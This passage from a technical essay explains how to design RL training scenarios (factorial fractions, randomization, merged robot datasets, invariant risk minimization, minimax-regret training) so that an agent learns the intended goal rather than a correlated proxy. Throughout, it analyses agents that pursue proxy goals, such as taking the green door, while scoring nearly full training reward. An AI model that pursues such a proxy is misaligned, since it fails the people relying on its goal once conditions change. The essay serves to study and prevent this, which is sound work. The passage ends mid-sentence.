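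The original eight have I = ABD = ACE = BCDE, and the reversed eight have I = −ABD = −ACE = BCDE. Only BCDE is constant across all sixteen, and multiplying it by A gives

A = ABCDE.

This set has resolution IV, so it is worse than E = ABCD by the usual measure, but it protects the goal better. Every scene appears with the address on one door and again with it on the other, so any rule that ignores the address earns 0.5, however complicated it is.

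| Scenarios | How to choose them | Resolution | Products aliased with A | Fewest factors in a wrong rule that earns full reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | D = AB, E = AC | III | BD, CE, ABCDE | 2 |
| 16 | E = ABCD | V | BCDE | 4 |
| 16 | The first eight, with the address on either door | IV | ABCDE | 5 |
| 32 | All combinations | – | none | no such rule |

Two scenarios in a single corridor, identical except for the side the address is on, would defeat every rule that ignores the address. But if the green door in that corridor is always on the left, the agent could learn to read the address only when the green door is on the left. Varying the surroundings guards against rules like this, which read the address only some of the time. The set with the movable address varies the surroundings less, because it includes only eight of the sixteen combinations of colour, distance, time and floor.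 The set with E = ABCD includes all sixteen, each with the address on one side only.

This method also requires a goal that can be moved without changing anything else. An address label can be moved this way, but moving cheese in a maze also changes the distance and the route to it.

### The price of twenty factors

With five two-valued factors, designers can choose between 8, 16 and 32 scenarios, and most would build all 32. With twenty factors there are 1,048,576 combinations, so being able to train on only a fraction of them starts to matter.

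Rao found a lower limit on the number of rows in an orthogonal array by counting columns. At strength 4, the columns to count are the constant column I, the 20 factor columns and the 190 products of two factors. Multiplying any two different columns in this list gives a product of between one and four factors. At strength 4 every such product sums to zero, so all 211 columns are orthogonal to each other. A table with N rows can have at most N orthogonal columns, so N must be at least 211. At strength 2, the same argument works only for I and the 20 factors, so N must be at least 21.

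The actual arrays are somewhat larger. At strength 2, all four combinations of any two factors must appear equally often, so the number of scenarios is a multiple of 4 and at least 24. At strength 4, the number is a multiple of 16 and at least 224. The Rao bound is only a lower limit, so an array of that size may not exist.

Moving the address helps here too. A 20-run array of strength 2 can cover the other 19 factors, and showing each run twice, once with the address on each door, takes 40 scenarios. Every rule that ignores the address then earns 0.5, and every wrong rule that combines the address with one or two other factors fails in at least five of the 40. Each scenario is a combination of the listed factors, which the generator can reuse in thousands of training episodes with different wall textures and floor plans.

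### Kinds of fraction

Regular fractions, which are built from formulas, come only in sizes that are powers of two, so twenty factors at strength 4 need at least 256 scenarios. Their advantage is that the defining relation gives all their aliases at once.

Plackett–Burman designs (1946) offer strength 2 at run counts between powers of two. The number of runs is a multiple of four, such as 12, 20 or 24, and N runs can hold up to N − 1 factors. The earlier example with 11 factors in 12 runs is one of these designs. Its partial aliasing would help in the corridor, because the day-and-night rule could earn at most two thirds of the reward, whereas it could earn all of it in the eight regular scenarios.

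Two fractions can have the same resolution and still differ in quality. Lin and Stufken credit Fries and Hunter (1980) with a criterion for choosing between them, minimum aberration. It prefers the fraction with the fewest products of the shortest length in its defining relation, and settles ties by comparing the next length. Here are two ways to study seven factors in 32 scenarios:

- I = ABCF = BCDG = ADFG;
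- I = ABCDF = ABCEG = DEFG.

Both designs have resolution IV, but the first has three products of length four and the second has only one, so minimum aberration favours the second. The designer can then improve on it without adding combinations by choosing which letter stands for the goal. A is a better choice than D, because D is aliased with EFG, a product of three factors, while A's shortest aliases, BCDF and BCEG, have four factors each.

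Covering arrays have a weaker requirement, which is that every combination of settings for any t factors appears at least once, no matter how often. This is enough for software testers, since a single failing run can reveal a bug, and it takes far fewer scenarios. For example, eight scenarios can cover all pairs of settings for twenty factors. In the first scenario, every factor is set to −1. Each factor is then set to +1 in a different four of the other seven scenarios, and there are 35 ways to choose those four. Any two of these sets of four overlap, and neither contains the other, so all four pairs of settings appear for any two factors.

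One appearance of each combination may be far too few for training. Two factors in that array can agree in six of the eight scenarios, so following a proxy could earn 0.75. Even the 200 corridors where "take the green door" earns 0.95 pass the covering test for address and colour. A covering array is useful for checking that a generator's output includes every combination, but the frequencies need a separate check.

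### Whether learners prefer simple rules

A high-resolution design excludes simple proxies but not all complicated ones, so it protects less the more often learners pick up complicated rules. Relying on it means assuming that they rarely do. Statisticians make a similar assumption, called sparsity of effects, that only a few effects matter in the systems they study and that those are mostly simple.

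Box and Hunter base their case for treating interactions among several factors as negligible on "smoothness and similarity". The response to a continuous variable usually changes smoothly, and when experimenters compare distinct options, such as two solvents, they usually expect the options to behave alike in some respects. In a worked example with four factors, Box and Hunter ran both halves of the full set of combinations, which let them separate the first factor's effect (5.6) from that of the three-factor interaction aliased with it (−0.2). Even so, they thought it too strong to assume in advance that such interactions are negligible, and suggested adopting the assumption tentatively and checking it as results come in.

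These arguments concern solvents and temperatures, so evidence about which rules a neural network adopts has to come from experiments on networks.

In *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023) trained networks on functions of ±1 inputs, withheld some combinations of inputs, and examined what the networks computed on the withheld ones. Any such function can be written as a weighted sum of products of these inputs. The researchers proved that training three simple kinds of model leads to the function that fits the training data with as little weight as possible on long products. In their experiments, encoder-only Transformers, which read their whole input at once, tended to learn the same kind of function.

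In the eight corridors, a learner with this bias would choose A over BD, CE and ABCDE, even though all four earn full reward. The bias does not help against proxies that are as simple as the goal. If the green door always had the address, the lowest-degree function would be (A + B)/2, which gives no answer when A and B point to different doors.

When the goal is more complicated than a proxy, the bias works against the designer. One of Abbe and colleagues' examples is a majority vote among three voters, with training data in which the first two never both vote no. The true function is

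(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃) / 2,

with degree 3. A function of degree 2 fits the same data:

(x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃) / 2.

If the first two vote no and the third votes yes, the majority is no, but the second function gives +1, which means yes. Something similar happens when a factor never changes. Suppose the intended goal is "go to the address by day and the other door at night", which is A × D, and every training scenario takes place by day. The lowest-degree rule is then A, which omits the exception for night. Goals with exceptions therefore need higher strength than simple goals, at least for the factors that trigger the exceptions.

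The bias also has limits. Abbe and colleagues found that at very large learning rates, and in some other architectures, the learned function can include some higher-degree terms. The bias may also weaken when the function depends on many inputs, or in Transformers that attend only to earlier parts of the input, as most chatbots do. *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen for non-Boolean Functions* (Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe, 2024) found that when inputs have more than two settings, coded simply as integers, Transformers may not learn the lowest-degree function.

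An agent that sees pixels has inputs even less like the designer's table of ±1s, and a product of two factors in that table may be a single feature on the agent's screen. For example, B × C is +1 when the green door is also the nearer one, which the agent might see as one large patch of green.

Experiments on trained agents have not settled the matter. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, researchers trained maze agents to reach objects of a particular colour and shape, then offered them pairs of objects they had not encountered together. A single score for each object predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of held-out pairs. The researchers then averaged the scores over all objects of one colour or one shape. These averages, which are single-factor effects, would hide any preference for red crosses beyond the agent's preferences for red and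 for crosses.

Sparsity is therefore a reasonable guide to which proxies to exclude first, but a weak reason to ignore the others. If the designer suspects a particular conditional rule, it is safest to include every combination of the factors in that rule. Lin and Stufken describe grouped orthogonal arrays, which do this for chosen groups of factors without raising the strength of the whole array. One of their examples fits ten factors with three settings each into 27 runs, with strength 2 overall and strength 3 within groups of four, three and three factors.

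### When a fraction is worth the trouble

The case for training on only a fraction of the combinations is strongest when each one takes time or money, for example because an artist has to model it, someone has to arrange objects for a robot arm, or a person has to grade the result. If resetting a robot's workspace takes ten minutes, 40 combinations take less than seven hours, while all 1,048,576 would take about twenty years.

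Companies that test several changes to a website at once have a similar shortage, because each combination uses up visitors. In *Design-Driven Inference for Online Experiments*, Yu, Zhao and Zhu (2026) show that if the assignment of visitors confounds the effect of interest with a nuisance effect, no later analysis can separate the two, so they plan the assignment and the analysis together. A learner is worse off than their analyst because it doesn't know which effect is the nuisance.

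When a simulator can generate scenarios with little compute, setting each factor independently at random in every scenario is simpler. In 100,000 scenarios with twenty factors, fewer than a tenth of all combinations can appear, but each combination of any four factors appears about 6,250 times. Chance correlations between two factors are typically around 1/√n, where n is the number of scenarios. That is about 0.003 for 100,000 scenarios and 0.25 for 16, so planning the combinations matters mainly for small sets.

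Random sampling cannot fix a coupling inside the generator, no matter how many scenarios are sampled. Suppose the program uses three independent coin flips to choose which door has the address, which is green and which is nearer. A later step then discards any corridor where the door with the address is neither green nor nearer, because a tester found those corridors too hard. Each line of code looks harmless, but only three equally common cases remain: the door with the address is green and nearer, green only, or nearer only. "Take the green door" now earns two thirds of the reward instead of half.

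Worse, whenever the green door is also the nearer one, the address is on it. An agent can take that door without reading anything, read the address only when colour and distance disagree, and earn full reward in every scenario the generator produces. The designer can't see this from the three coin flips and has to calculate the aliases from the finished scenarios, after every filter and repair step has run. A carefully chosen fraction needs the same check if the generator can discard or alter scenarios after reading the table.

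## Randomizing the factors that are not balanced

A chosen fraction balances only the factors in the designer's table. A finished corridor also has wallpaper, shadows, scuff marks and thousands of other details, and any of them could correlate with the address. Nobody can list them all, so designers usually randomize them.

### Fisher's reason for randomizing

The British statistician Ronald Fisher developed the argument for randomization in the 1920s at Rothamsted, an agricultural research station. In *The arrangement of field experiments*, Fisher (1926) made a first attempt at principles that would increase precision and give a valid estimate of error. Plots in a field differ in drainage, soil depth, shade and other things that affect a crop. An experimenter who uses judgement to pick the plots for a new fertiliser may favour the better soil without noticing. If chance decides which plots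 get the fertiliser, the soil cannot influence the choice. Fisher wrote that randomizing relieves the experimenter of "the anxiety of considering innumerable causes" (quoted in Saint-Mont, 2015, *Randomization Does Not Help Much, Comparability Does*).

*Fisher's Game with the Devil* (Senn, 1994) discusses a 1938 letter in which Fisher considered the extreme case. "Let the Devil choose the yields of the plots to his liking," Fisher wrote, and the experiment is still unbiased if chance assigns the treatments. The same holds for the delivery agent. If the Devil furnishes the corridor and the program then tosses a fair coin to decide which door gets the address, any rule based on the furnishings alone will pick the right door half the time on average, even if the designer doesn't know what the furnishings are.

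People choose less randomly than a coin flip does. Fisher imagined asking thousands of radio listeners to guess a playing card by telepathy. If the card were the Queen of Diamonds, more than one listener in 52 would get it right, because people guess red cards more often than black ones. A programmer who places 200 addresses "at random" by hand probably favours some placements too.

The guarantee holds only on average over many repetitions. *Psychedelic-assisted therapy as a complex intervention*, an article on clinical trials, points out that an individual trial can still be unbalanced, especially if it is small or many characteristics matter. Senn gives an extreme example in which one coin toss decides between two mirror-image schedules of drug and placebo over eight treatment periods. Someone who knows both schedules can arrange the readings so that the drug looks either perfectly effective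 or perfectly harmful, depending on the toss. The two errors average to zero, but the experimenter sees only one of them. A generator has the same flaw if it tosses one coin for the whole training set to decide whether the address is always or never on the green door.

Randomization also does not protect against cues that depend on the result of the coin toss. If the address label casts a small shadow, the shadow marks the correct door in every scenario. In drug trials, a drug's taste or colour could similarly reveal who is getting it, so researchers use a placebo that looks and tastes the same. The equivalent in the corridor is to put labels on both doors that are identical except for the address.

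### Domain randomization

Robotics researchers use randomization under the name domain randomization. As Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) describe it in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, a designer identifies the parts of a simulator whose real values are uncertain and varies them during training. Let ξ stand for these parameters and P for the distribution the program draws them from. Training then looks for the policy π with the highest average return:

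max over π of E_{ξ∼P}[return of π in the simulator with parameters ξ].

One team varied friction, mass, table height and several other parameters in simulation, which let a robot trained there push a puck to a target in the real world.

The method is mainly meant to prepare an agent for the real world, which the simulator matches only roughly. It can also separate a goal from its proxies, but only from proxies that depend on the factors it randomizes. If the door with the address is always green, varying the friction of the corridor floor won't separate the address from the color. Likewise, CoinRun's varied layouts didn't separate the coin from its fixed position at the end of the level.

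Randomizing a factor doesn't ensure that the agent performs well across the factor's whole range. Vinitsky and colleagues trained Half Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, with friction coefficients between 0.1 and 0.9 and varying body mass. When they tested it over the same ranges, its average reward was 3,864, compared with 5,659 for an agent trained without randomization. The randomized agent was much better at low friction but worse elsewhere. Its training was supposed to maximize this average, so the researchers attributed the result partly to optimization difficulties. With a friction range of 0.5 to 1.5, the randomized agent was the most robust of those they compared, including agents trained against adversaries. On a one-legged hopper, randomization raised the average reward from 1,182 to 2,662.

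### How large chance correlations get

Even when every draw is independent, some details will match the goal by luck. Take n scenarios and m irrelevant features, each with two equally likely settings. The earlier figure of about 1/√n is for a single feature, but an agent could pick up whichever feature matches best. The largest of the m correlations, ignoring signs, is roughly

√(2 ln m / n).

Fan, Shao and Zhou (2015), in *Are Discoveries Spurious?*, provide the basis for this formula. They proved that for uncorrelated features and large n, n times the square of the largest correlation behaves like the largest of m squared standard normal values, which is about 2 ln m. For 1,000 irrelevant features, the formula gives:

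| Scenarios | Largest chance correlation | Average reward for following that feature |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 0.12 | 0.56 |
| 100,000 | 0.012 | 0.506 |

The approximation is rough for 16 scenarios, so direct counting is more accurate. About four of the 1,000 features will match the goal, or its opposite, in at least 14 of the 16 scenarios. The best feature usually matches in 14 or 15, which gives a correlation of 0.75 or 0.875. That is still strong enough to make a scuff mark look like an excellent predictor of the address.

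The number of scenarios needed to keep the largest correlation below a given level grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. Keeping it below 0.05 takes about 5,500 scenarios for 1,000 features and about 11,000 for a million.

Far more rules can be made by combining features than from single features, so more of them will match the goal by chance. A thousand features form 499,500 products of two, and about 15 of these will match the goal or its opposite in all of 16 scenarios. In 100,000 scenarios, the best product's correlation with the goal is only about 0.016. *Challenges of Big Data Analysis* (2013) warns that a weighted sum of just four irrelevant variables can correlate very highly with the target variable. By Fan and colleagues' result, the correlation of such a sum can be up to twice the largest single correlation when the number of scenarios is large.

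In these formulas, n is the number of independent draws, which may be far smaller than the number of training episodes. Suppose an artist models 16 corridors and the agent trains in them for 100,000 episodes. If the program picks new wallpaper for every episode, n is 100,000 for the wallpaper. But a crack painted into one corridor's wall is there every time that corridor appears, so n is only 16 for the crack.

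Medical researchers can rarely use large samples. Saint-Mont calculated how often chance produces comparable groups, counting two groups as comparable on a trait if the number of people who have it differs by no more than a fifth of the group's size. If half the population has each trait, two groups of five are comparable on all ten of ten independent traits only 1.5% of the time, compared with 70% for two groups of 50. Saint-Mont concludes that experimenters should rely on building comparable groups deliberately. *The role of causal criteria in causal inferences* quotes the epidemiologist Sander Greenland, who also warned that randomization does not prevent confounding, but noted that larger groups can make severe confounding as unlikely as one likes. The simplest answer is therefore to generate more scenarios when a simulator can do so with little compute, while Saint-Mont's advice is more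 useful for hand-built scenes or real robots.

### Blocking and restricted randomization

In blocking, the experimenter groups similar units into blocks, balances the treatments within each block, and randomizes the rest. In a field, a block might be a strip of neighbouring plots that gets every treatment once, in random order.

Each of the artist's 16 corridors can serve as a block. The program puts the address on the left in half of a corridor's episodes and on the right in the other half, in random order. The side the address is on is then uncorrelated with the crack in the wall and with anything else that stays the same within a corridor, whether or not anyone has noticed it. The smallest version of this method shows every scene once with the address on each door, as in the earlier 16-scenario set.

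Time can define blocks too. If each block of four consecutive episodes includes two with the address on the left and two with it on the right, in one of the six possible orders, no stretch of training can have many more episodes with the address on one side than on the other.

More generally, restricted randomization means choosing at random among only the arrangements that meet some condition. A program could draw 200 scenarios at random and redraw them if the address's correlation with any of 19 listed factors exceeds 0.1. About one set in 17 would pass, so a computer would find one almost immediately. Saint-Mont describes minimization, a procedure that clinical trials use when patients arrive one by one. The trial assigns each new patient to the group where they would upset the balance least, either always or with a better-than-even chance. A generator could use the same procedure to choose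 a door for the address in each new scene.

Every condition reduces the number of possible arrangements. Sixteen scenarios with eight addresses on each side can be arranged in 12,870 ways, but only 256 remain if the scenarios form eight pairs with one address on each side. Senn's trial with the single coin had only two. With only two arrangements, an unlisted feature that matches one may match the other in reverse, so choosing between them at random doesn't protect against it.

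Balancing each factor separately can also leave their combinations unbalanced. In one of Saint-Mont's examples, an old man and a young woman get the treatment, while an old woman and a young man do not. Age and sex are both balanced, but their product identifies the treated group exactly, just as colour and time of day together identified the address in the eight corridors. The condition for accepting a random set should therefore cover any products that the designer considers plausible proxies.

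### How randomization fails unnoticed

*Errors in the implementation, analysis, and reporting of randomization*, a guide for nutrition researchers, warns that departures from randomization can bias results. Senn cites a comparison of clinical trials that found some evidence of biased allocation in trials that were not both randomized and blind. People who knew which treatment was next seem to have interfered. Ordinary code in a generator can also bias allocation.

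A common cause is a shared seed. Programs produce "random" numbers by a fixed calculation from a starting number, the seed, so the same seed always gives the same sequence. If one function uses the scenario's seed to place the address and another restarts from the same seed to choose the green door, both may get the same first number and always choose the same door. Testing each function separately would not reveal the problem, since each picks the left door half the time.

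Using the scenario's number directly can be just as bad. Suppose a program puts the address on the left in even-numbered scenarios and chooses one of ten wallpapers by the number's last digit. Every wallpaper appears equally often, but five appear only with the address on the left and the other five only with it on the right. The correlation between the wallpaper's number and the address's side is just 0.17, so a designer who looks only at correlations could miss that the wallpaper completely determines the side. A table counting how often each wallpaper appears with each side would show this. Giving each factor its own independent stream of random numbers avoids both faults.

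Curricula, which start with easy scenarios and move on to harder ones, make factors depend on the stage of training. If the address is on the nearer door in the first 20,000 of 100,000 episodes, and its placement is independent of distance after that, the overall correlation between the address and the nearer door is only 0.2. But during those first 20,000 episodes, when the agent has learned nothing else yet, taking the nearer door earns full reward.

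A curriculum can create a correlation between two factors even if the program always draws them independently. Suppose the address and the green door are each on the right 80% of the time in the first half of training and 20% of the time in the second half. Their positions are independent within each half. Over all of training, however, their correlation is 0.36, because both tend to be on the right early and on the left later.

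Filters can depend on the agent as well as on the scene. For example, some training methods keep only the episodes in which the agent succeeded. If an early agent takes the green door 80% of the time in corridors where colour and address are independent, the green door has the address in 80% of the successful episodes. Colour and address then have a correlation of 0.6 in those episodes, and further training on them would strengthen the agent's habit of taking the green door.

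### Merged sources of robot data

Combining datasets from several sources has the same effect as the two-stage curriculum. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) studied this effect in Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot episodes. In a simulator, they told three robot policies trained on this collection to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one source. All three consistently went to pick up a Coke can, a task found only in another source.

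The collection consists of smaller datasets recorded separately, often with few tasks and similar-looking scenes. Of its 182,158 tasks, only 165 appear in more than one dataset. A policy may therefore be able to infer the task from the look of the scene and ignore the instruction.

Xing and colleagues derived a formula for the simplest case, two equally large sources. Let u be a factor that matters to the task, such as the object's position, and v one that does not, such as the camera's viewpoint. The two are independent within each source, and the sources have no positions or viewpoints in common. Entropy, written H, measures how varied a factor is. For k equally common settings it is log₂ k bits. Mutual information, written I, measures how many bits one factor reveals about the other. The researchers scale it to run from 0, for independent factors, to 1, when each factor determines the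 other:

Ī = 2I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v)).

The derivation has three steps.

1. The viewpoint reveals which source a scene comes from, and nothing more about the position. With two equally large sources, I(u, v) is 1 bit.
2. The entropy of each factor in the merged data is its average entropy within the sources, plus 1 bit for which source the scene comes from.
3. Let C be the sum of the four entropies within the sources, H(u₁) + H(u₂) + H(v₁) + H(v₂). Then H(u) + H(v) = C/2 + 2, so Ī = 4/(C + 4).

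| Positions per source | Viewpoints per source | C | 4/(C + 4) | Share of H(u) that the viewpoint reveals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 16 | 16 | 16 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 16 | 8 | 0.33 | 1.00 |

Xing and colleagues conclude that more variety within each source weakens the misleading correlation. But the viewpoint still reveals 1 bit about the position in every row, and variety lowers Ī only by increasing the total entropy. In the last row, Ī is as low as it is with four positions and four viewpoints, even though the viewpoint completely determines the position. To measure how much an irrelevant factor reveals about the goal, a designer should therefore divide I(u, v) by H(u), as in the last column.

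The paper also gives an upper limit on Ī for overlapping sources, and this limit is 0 when the sources share all their settings. It holds if the shared settings are equally common in both sources, but not in general. The two-stage curriculum is a counterexample if we treat its halves as two sources. Both halves include every side for the address and the green door, so the limit would be 0, but the correlation is 0.36 because the frequencies of those settings differ between the halves.

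Xing and colleagues then tested their ideas in LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves a bowl onto a red plate. Ten tasks differ in the bowl's starting position and the matching instruction, and each has 200 demonstrations. They paired one set of bowl positions with one range of camera angles, and a second set with a second range. They trained a policy on both pairings, then swapped the pairings and recorded how often the policy succeeded. People also watched videos of the trials and scored each trial 1 for a clear shortcut, 0.5 for ambiguous behaviour and 0 for no shortcut.

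The study tested three policies. Diffusion Policy takes no instructions, MiniVLA has under a billion parameters, and π₀ had already trained on large robot datasets. All three went from complete failure to some success as the researchers widened the range of viewpoints within each source or moved the two sources' ranges closer together. The shortcut scores improved before the success rates did. Using up to five bowl positions per source instead of one helped MiniVLA and π₀, which take instructions, but not Diffusion Policy. The amounts of variation needed probably don't transfer to other tasks, because the researchers chose viewpoints around the point where each policy's behaviour changed.

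Adding variety lowered performance when the variety was tied to the task. When the researchers increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten but gave each of the ten tasks its own viewpoint, MiniVLA's success rate on swapped pairings of task and viewpoint dropped to zero. Similar links between scene and task can arise by accident in real recordings. In one dataset from Berkeley, people moving in the background happened to change the scene at about the same times as the task changed. In another dataset, the lighting changed occasionally but independently of the task, and the researchers did not expect this to cause shortcuts.

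### Repairing the merged data

Xing and colleagues also tested π₀ on a real robot arm with two cameras. They recorded 20 demonstrations of putting a tissue bag on a plate, all from the left camera, and 20 of putting a snack bag on it, all from the right. Both bags were on the table every time. They fine-tuned the policy on these demonstrations, then tested it with the cameras swapped, running ten trials per condition.

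| Training data | Shortcut score | Success rate with cameras swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrations | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Plus a third object, recorded from both cameras | 0 | 0.75 |
| Plus artificial images from the other camera's viewpoint | 0.15 | 0.55 |

The third object worked best, even though it left one proxy fully aliased with the goal. The tissue bag still appeared as the target only from the left and the snack bag only from the right. A policy could have matched every demonstration by following instructions about the third object and otherwise choosing the target by camera viewpoint. With so few trials, this result is weak evidence that learners generally avoid such conditional rules. The artificial images remove the aliasing by showing each task from both viewpoints, but their success depends on how realistic they are.

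In another experiment, Xing and colleagues recorded a banana only from the left camera with a yellow tablecloth, and a watermelon only from the right camera without one. They then used image-editing models to paste each object into the other's scenes. In real-world tests, this reduced the shortcut score from 0.8 to about 0.25. The method works only if the recorded arm movements are still right for the new object, and the researchers have not shown that it works for all of Open X-Embodiment. For new data, they recommend fixing the less important factors and systematically varying the ones that matter. Fixing a factor stops it from correlating with the goal in training, but does not determine what the agent will do when that factor changes later.

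### Counting sources in invariant risk minimization

Researchers who cannot change the data can try to exploit the differences between sources. Invariant risk minimization, which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, looks for features from which a single classifier makes the best possible predictions in every source at once. The idea is that a misleading correlation will be stronger in some sources than in others, while the correct relationship stays the same. (Papers on this method call a source an "environment", but it is a whole collection of examples rather than one scenario.)

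Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked out how many sources the method needs. In their model, some features have the same relationship to the correct answer in every source, while d others relate to it differently in each. If the data are a linear mixture of these features, the method finds the right predictor when there are more than d sources. With d or fewer, the best solution by the method's own criterion generally relies on some of the d misleading features, even with unlimited data from each source.

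For example, suppose colour and distance are the only misleading features and are equally noisy. In the first source, colour predicts the right answer with strength 2 and distance with strength 1. In the second, these strengths are reversed. The sum of the two features has strength 3 in both sources, so it looks as stable as the address. In a third source where both features have strength 1, the sum has a strength of only 2. No other combination of colour and distance has the same non-zero strength in all three sources. Each extra source rules out one more dimension of such combinations, so 1,000 misleading features require 1,001 sources.

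Rosenfeld and colleagues found that even this many sources offer no guarantee when the data depend on the features in a non-linear way. They constructed a predictor that looks right on almost all the training data but has almost zero accuracy in a new source where the misleading correlations are reversed. Sources that roughly cover the whole range of possibilities would prevent this, but ordinary training should then work just as well.

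Later work changed how many sources are needed but still required them to differ. *Iterative Feature Matching* (Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2021) proposed an algorithm for which, in a variant of the same model, the number of sources needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of misleading features. Going from a thousand features to a million would then roughly double the sources needed, rather than multiply them by a thousand. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) described a simple case where the original method selects the predictor that generalizes worse. In text classification, *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) created training sets with misleading correlations of different strengths, because the method cannot work without such differences.

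These counts matter most to people who use existing data, as many robotics teams do. A designer who controls the data generator can set the strength of a misleading correlation to zero by drawing the misleading factor independently of the goal. In Rosenfeld and colleagues' model, a feature with zero strength adds nothing to the best predictor, so a single data source is enough.

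## How often goal and proxy must come apart in training

Scenarios that separate the goal from a proxy affect training only if the agent encounters them often enough for the reward lost by pursuing the proxy to matter.

### How a small loss can hide a wrong goal

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, by Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, works out when scenarios that distinguish the goal from the proxy are too rare in training. Let α be their share of the training distribution and β their share once the agent is in use. Every scenario either distinguishes the two by a margin C or does not distinguish them at all. Returns run from 0 to 1. Training rarely finds the best policy, so suppose it can end with any policy whose average return is within ε of the best.

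The paper proves that if α ≤ ε, the policies that training could end with include one that pursues the proxy everywhere. In use, that policy falls short of the best return by more than βC. During training, it loses nothing in non-distinguishing scenarios and at most 1 in distinguishing ones. Distinguishing scenarios make up a share α of training, so the average loss is at most α and therefore within ε. In use, the policy loses more than C in each of a share β of scenarios, so its average loss is more than βC.

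Suppose the green door has the address in 99% of training corridors, so α is 1%, and training gets within 2% of the best return.

| Agent | Training | In use, colour unrelated to address | In use, green door always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the address, never slips | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Takes the green door | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Reads the address, slips in 2% of scenarios | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

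All three agents are within the 2% tolerance. The last agent has the right goal but earns less reward in training than the one that takes the green door, so choosing the agent with more reward would select the wrong goal. The theorem shows only that training could end with the proxy. Whether it does also depends on which features the learner tends to favor.

Raising α to 10% lowers the green-door agent's training reward to 0.90, which is outside the tolerance. But an agent that follows the proxy only some of the time can stay within it. Suppose the corridors have five equally common wallpapers, and the agent takes the green door where the wallpaper is striped but pursues the intended goal elsewhere. It then fails in a fifth of the mismatches and loses 0.02 on average, which is within the tolerance. In a building with striped wallpaper throughout, it would always take the green door.

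### Minimizing the worst regret

Regret is the best return possible in a scenario minus the return the agent gets there. The green-door agent's average regret in training is only 0.01, but its regret in every mismatch is 1. Training for minimax expected regret takes advantage of this difference. A second program, the adversary, looks for the training distribution on which the agent's expected regret is highest, while the agent learns to keep even that regret low:

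min over π of max over Λ of E_{θ∼Λ}[regret of π in θ].

Here π is the agent's policy, θ a scenario, and Λ any distribution over the scenarios the generator can produce.

Suppose training gets within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the agent's return in use is then also within ε of the best, whatever β is:

1. The agent can see which scenario it is in, so some policy acts optimally in all of them. The lowest possible worst-case regret is therefore 0, and the trained agent's is at most ε.
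2. The distribution of scenarios in use is one that the adversary could have chosen.
3. The agent's expected regret in use is therefore also at most ε.

The proof doesn't depend on what the proxy is, so the designer doesn't have to know. If a policy loses reward in some scenarios, the adversary can concentrate on those. For example, if the agent takes the green door only where the wallpaper is striped, the adversary can choose only mismatches with striped wallpaper. Conversely, a policy that stays within ε of the best return under every possible distribution has a worst-case regret of at most ε.

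One of the guarantee's two main conditions is that the generator can produce scenarios that separate the goal from its proxy. If the green door always has the address, the adversary has no mismatch to choose.

Second, the reward must be right in those scenarios, and a wrong reward does more damage here than in ordinary training. If the reward code checked for a green door frame, as in the earlier bug, an agent that went to the address would have a calculated regret of 1 in every mismatch. The adversary would then train it on mismatches until it learned to go to the green door instead.

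The guarantee also weakens if the agent cannot see everything relevant. Suppose fog sometimes hides the address and the colours give no clue. If the address is equally likely to be on either side, every policy has an expected regret of at least 0.5. The adversary can keep choosing foggy corridors, so the agent gains nothing by reducing its regret below 0.5 in clear ones. It could, for example, choose between the address and the green door by tossing a coin in each clear corridor. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) showed in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* that learning does stall when the adversary picks only scenarios whose regret cannot fall any further. They proposed a refined objective and an algorithm that keeps learning on the remaining scenarios.

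An agent with low regret can still do serious harm when it fails. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* criticizes measures that compare an agent only with the best possible one, because they cannot distinguish a mediocre result from a disastrous one. If the reward is 0 for every failed delivery, an agent that leaves 2% of parcels on the floor has the same regret as one that hands 2% of them to burglars.

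### Finding scenarios with high regret

To calculate regret exactly, the adversary would need to know the best possible return in every scenario. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, replaced it with the return of a second agent. Their method, PAIRED, trains three programs together. The protagonist is the agent that the designer wants to train, the antagonist is a second agent in the same scenarios, and the adversary builds the scenarios. In each scenario, both agents make several attempts, and the estimated regret is

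highest return of the antagonist − average return of the protagonist.

The protagonist learns to lower this number, while the other two learn to raise it. An impossible scenario doesn't help the adversary, because both agents earn 0 in it. An adversary that only minimized the agent's return would be rewarded for walling off the goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried such adversaries in a maze game where a mouse looks for cheese. For most training distributions, the cheese was out of reach in about 80% of the mazes the adversary stored, compared with about 18% of those from the ordinary generator. The agents did badly even in ordinary mazes.

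PAIRED can underestimate regret when the antagonist learns the same proxy as the protagonist. If both agents take the green door in a mismatch, both earn 0 and the estimated regret is 0, although the true regret is 1. The method detects a misplaced goal only if the antagonist sometimes does better than the protagonist.

Prioritized level replay does without a program that builds scenarios. It keeps a store, or buffer, of scenarios from an ordinary generator and returns to the most useful ones. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, gave it a robust version, which repeatedly does one of two things, chosen at random:

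1. **Search.** Draw new scenarios from the generator and run the agent in them without training it. Estimate its regret in each, and add a scenario to the buffer if its regret is among the highest so far.
2. **Replay.** Draw scenarios from the buffer, train the agent on them, and update their estimated regrets.

The estimates go out of date as the agent changes. The original method, described in *Prioritized Level Replay* (2020), therefore draws from the buffer with probabilities

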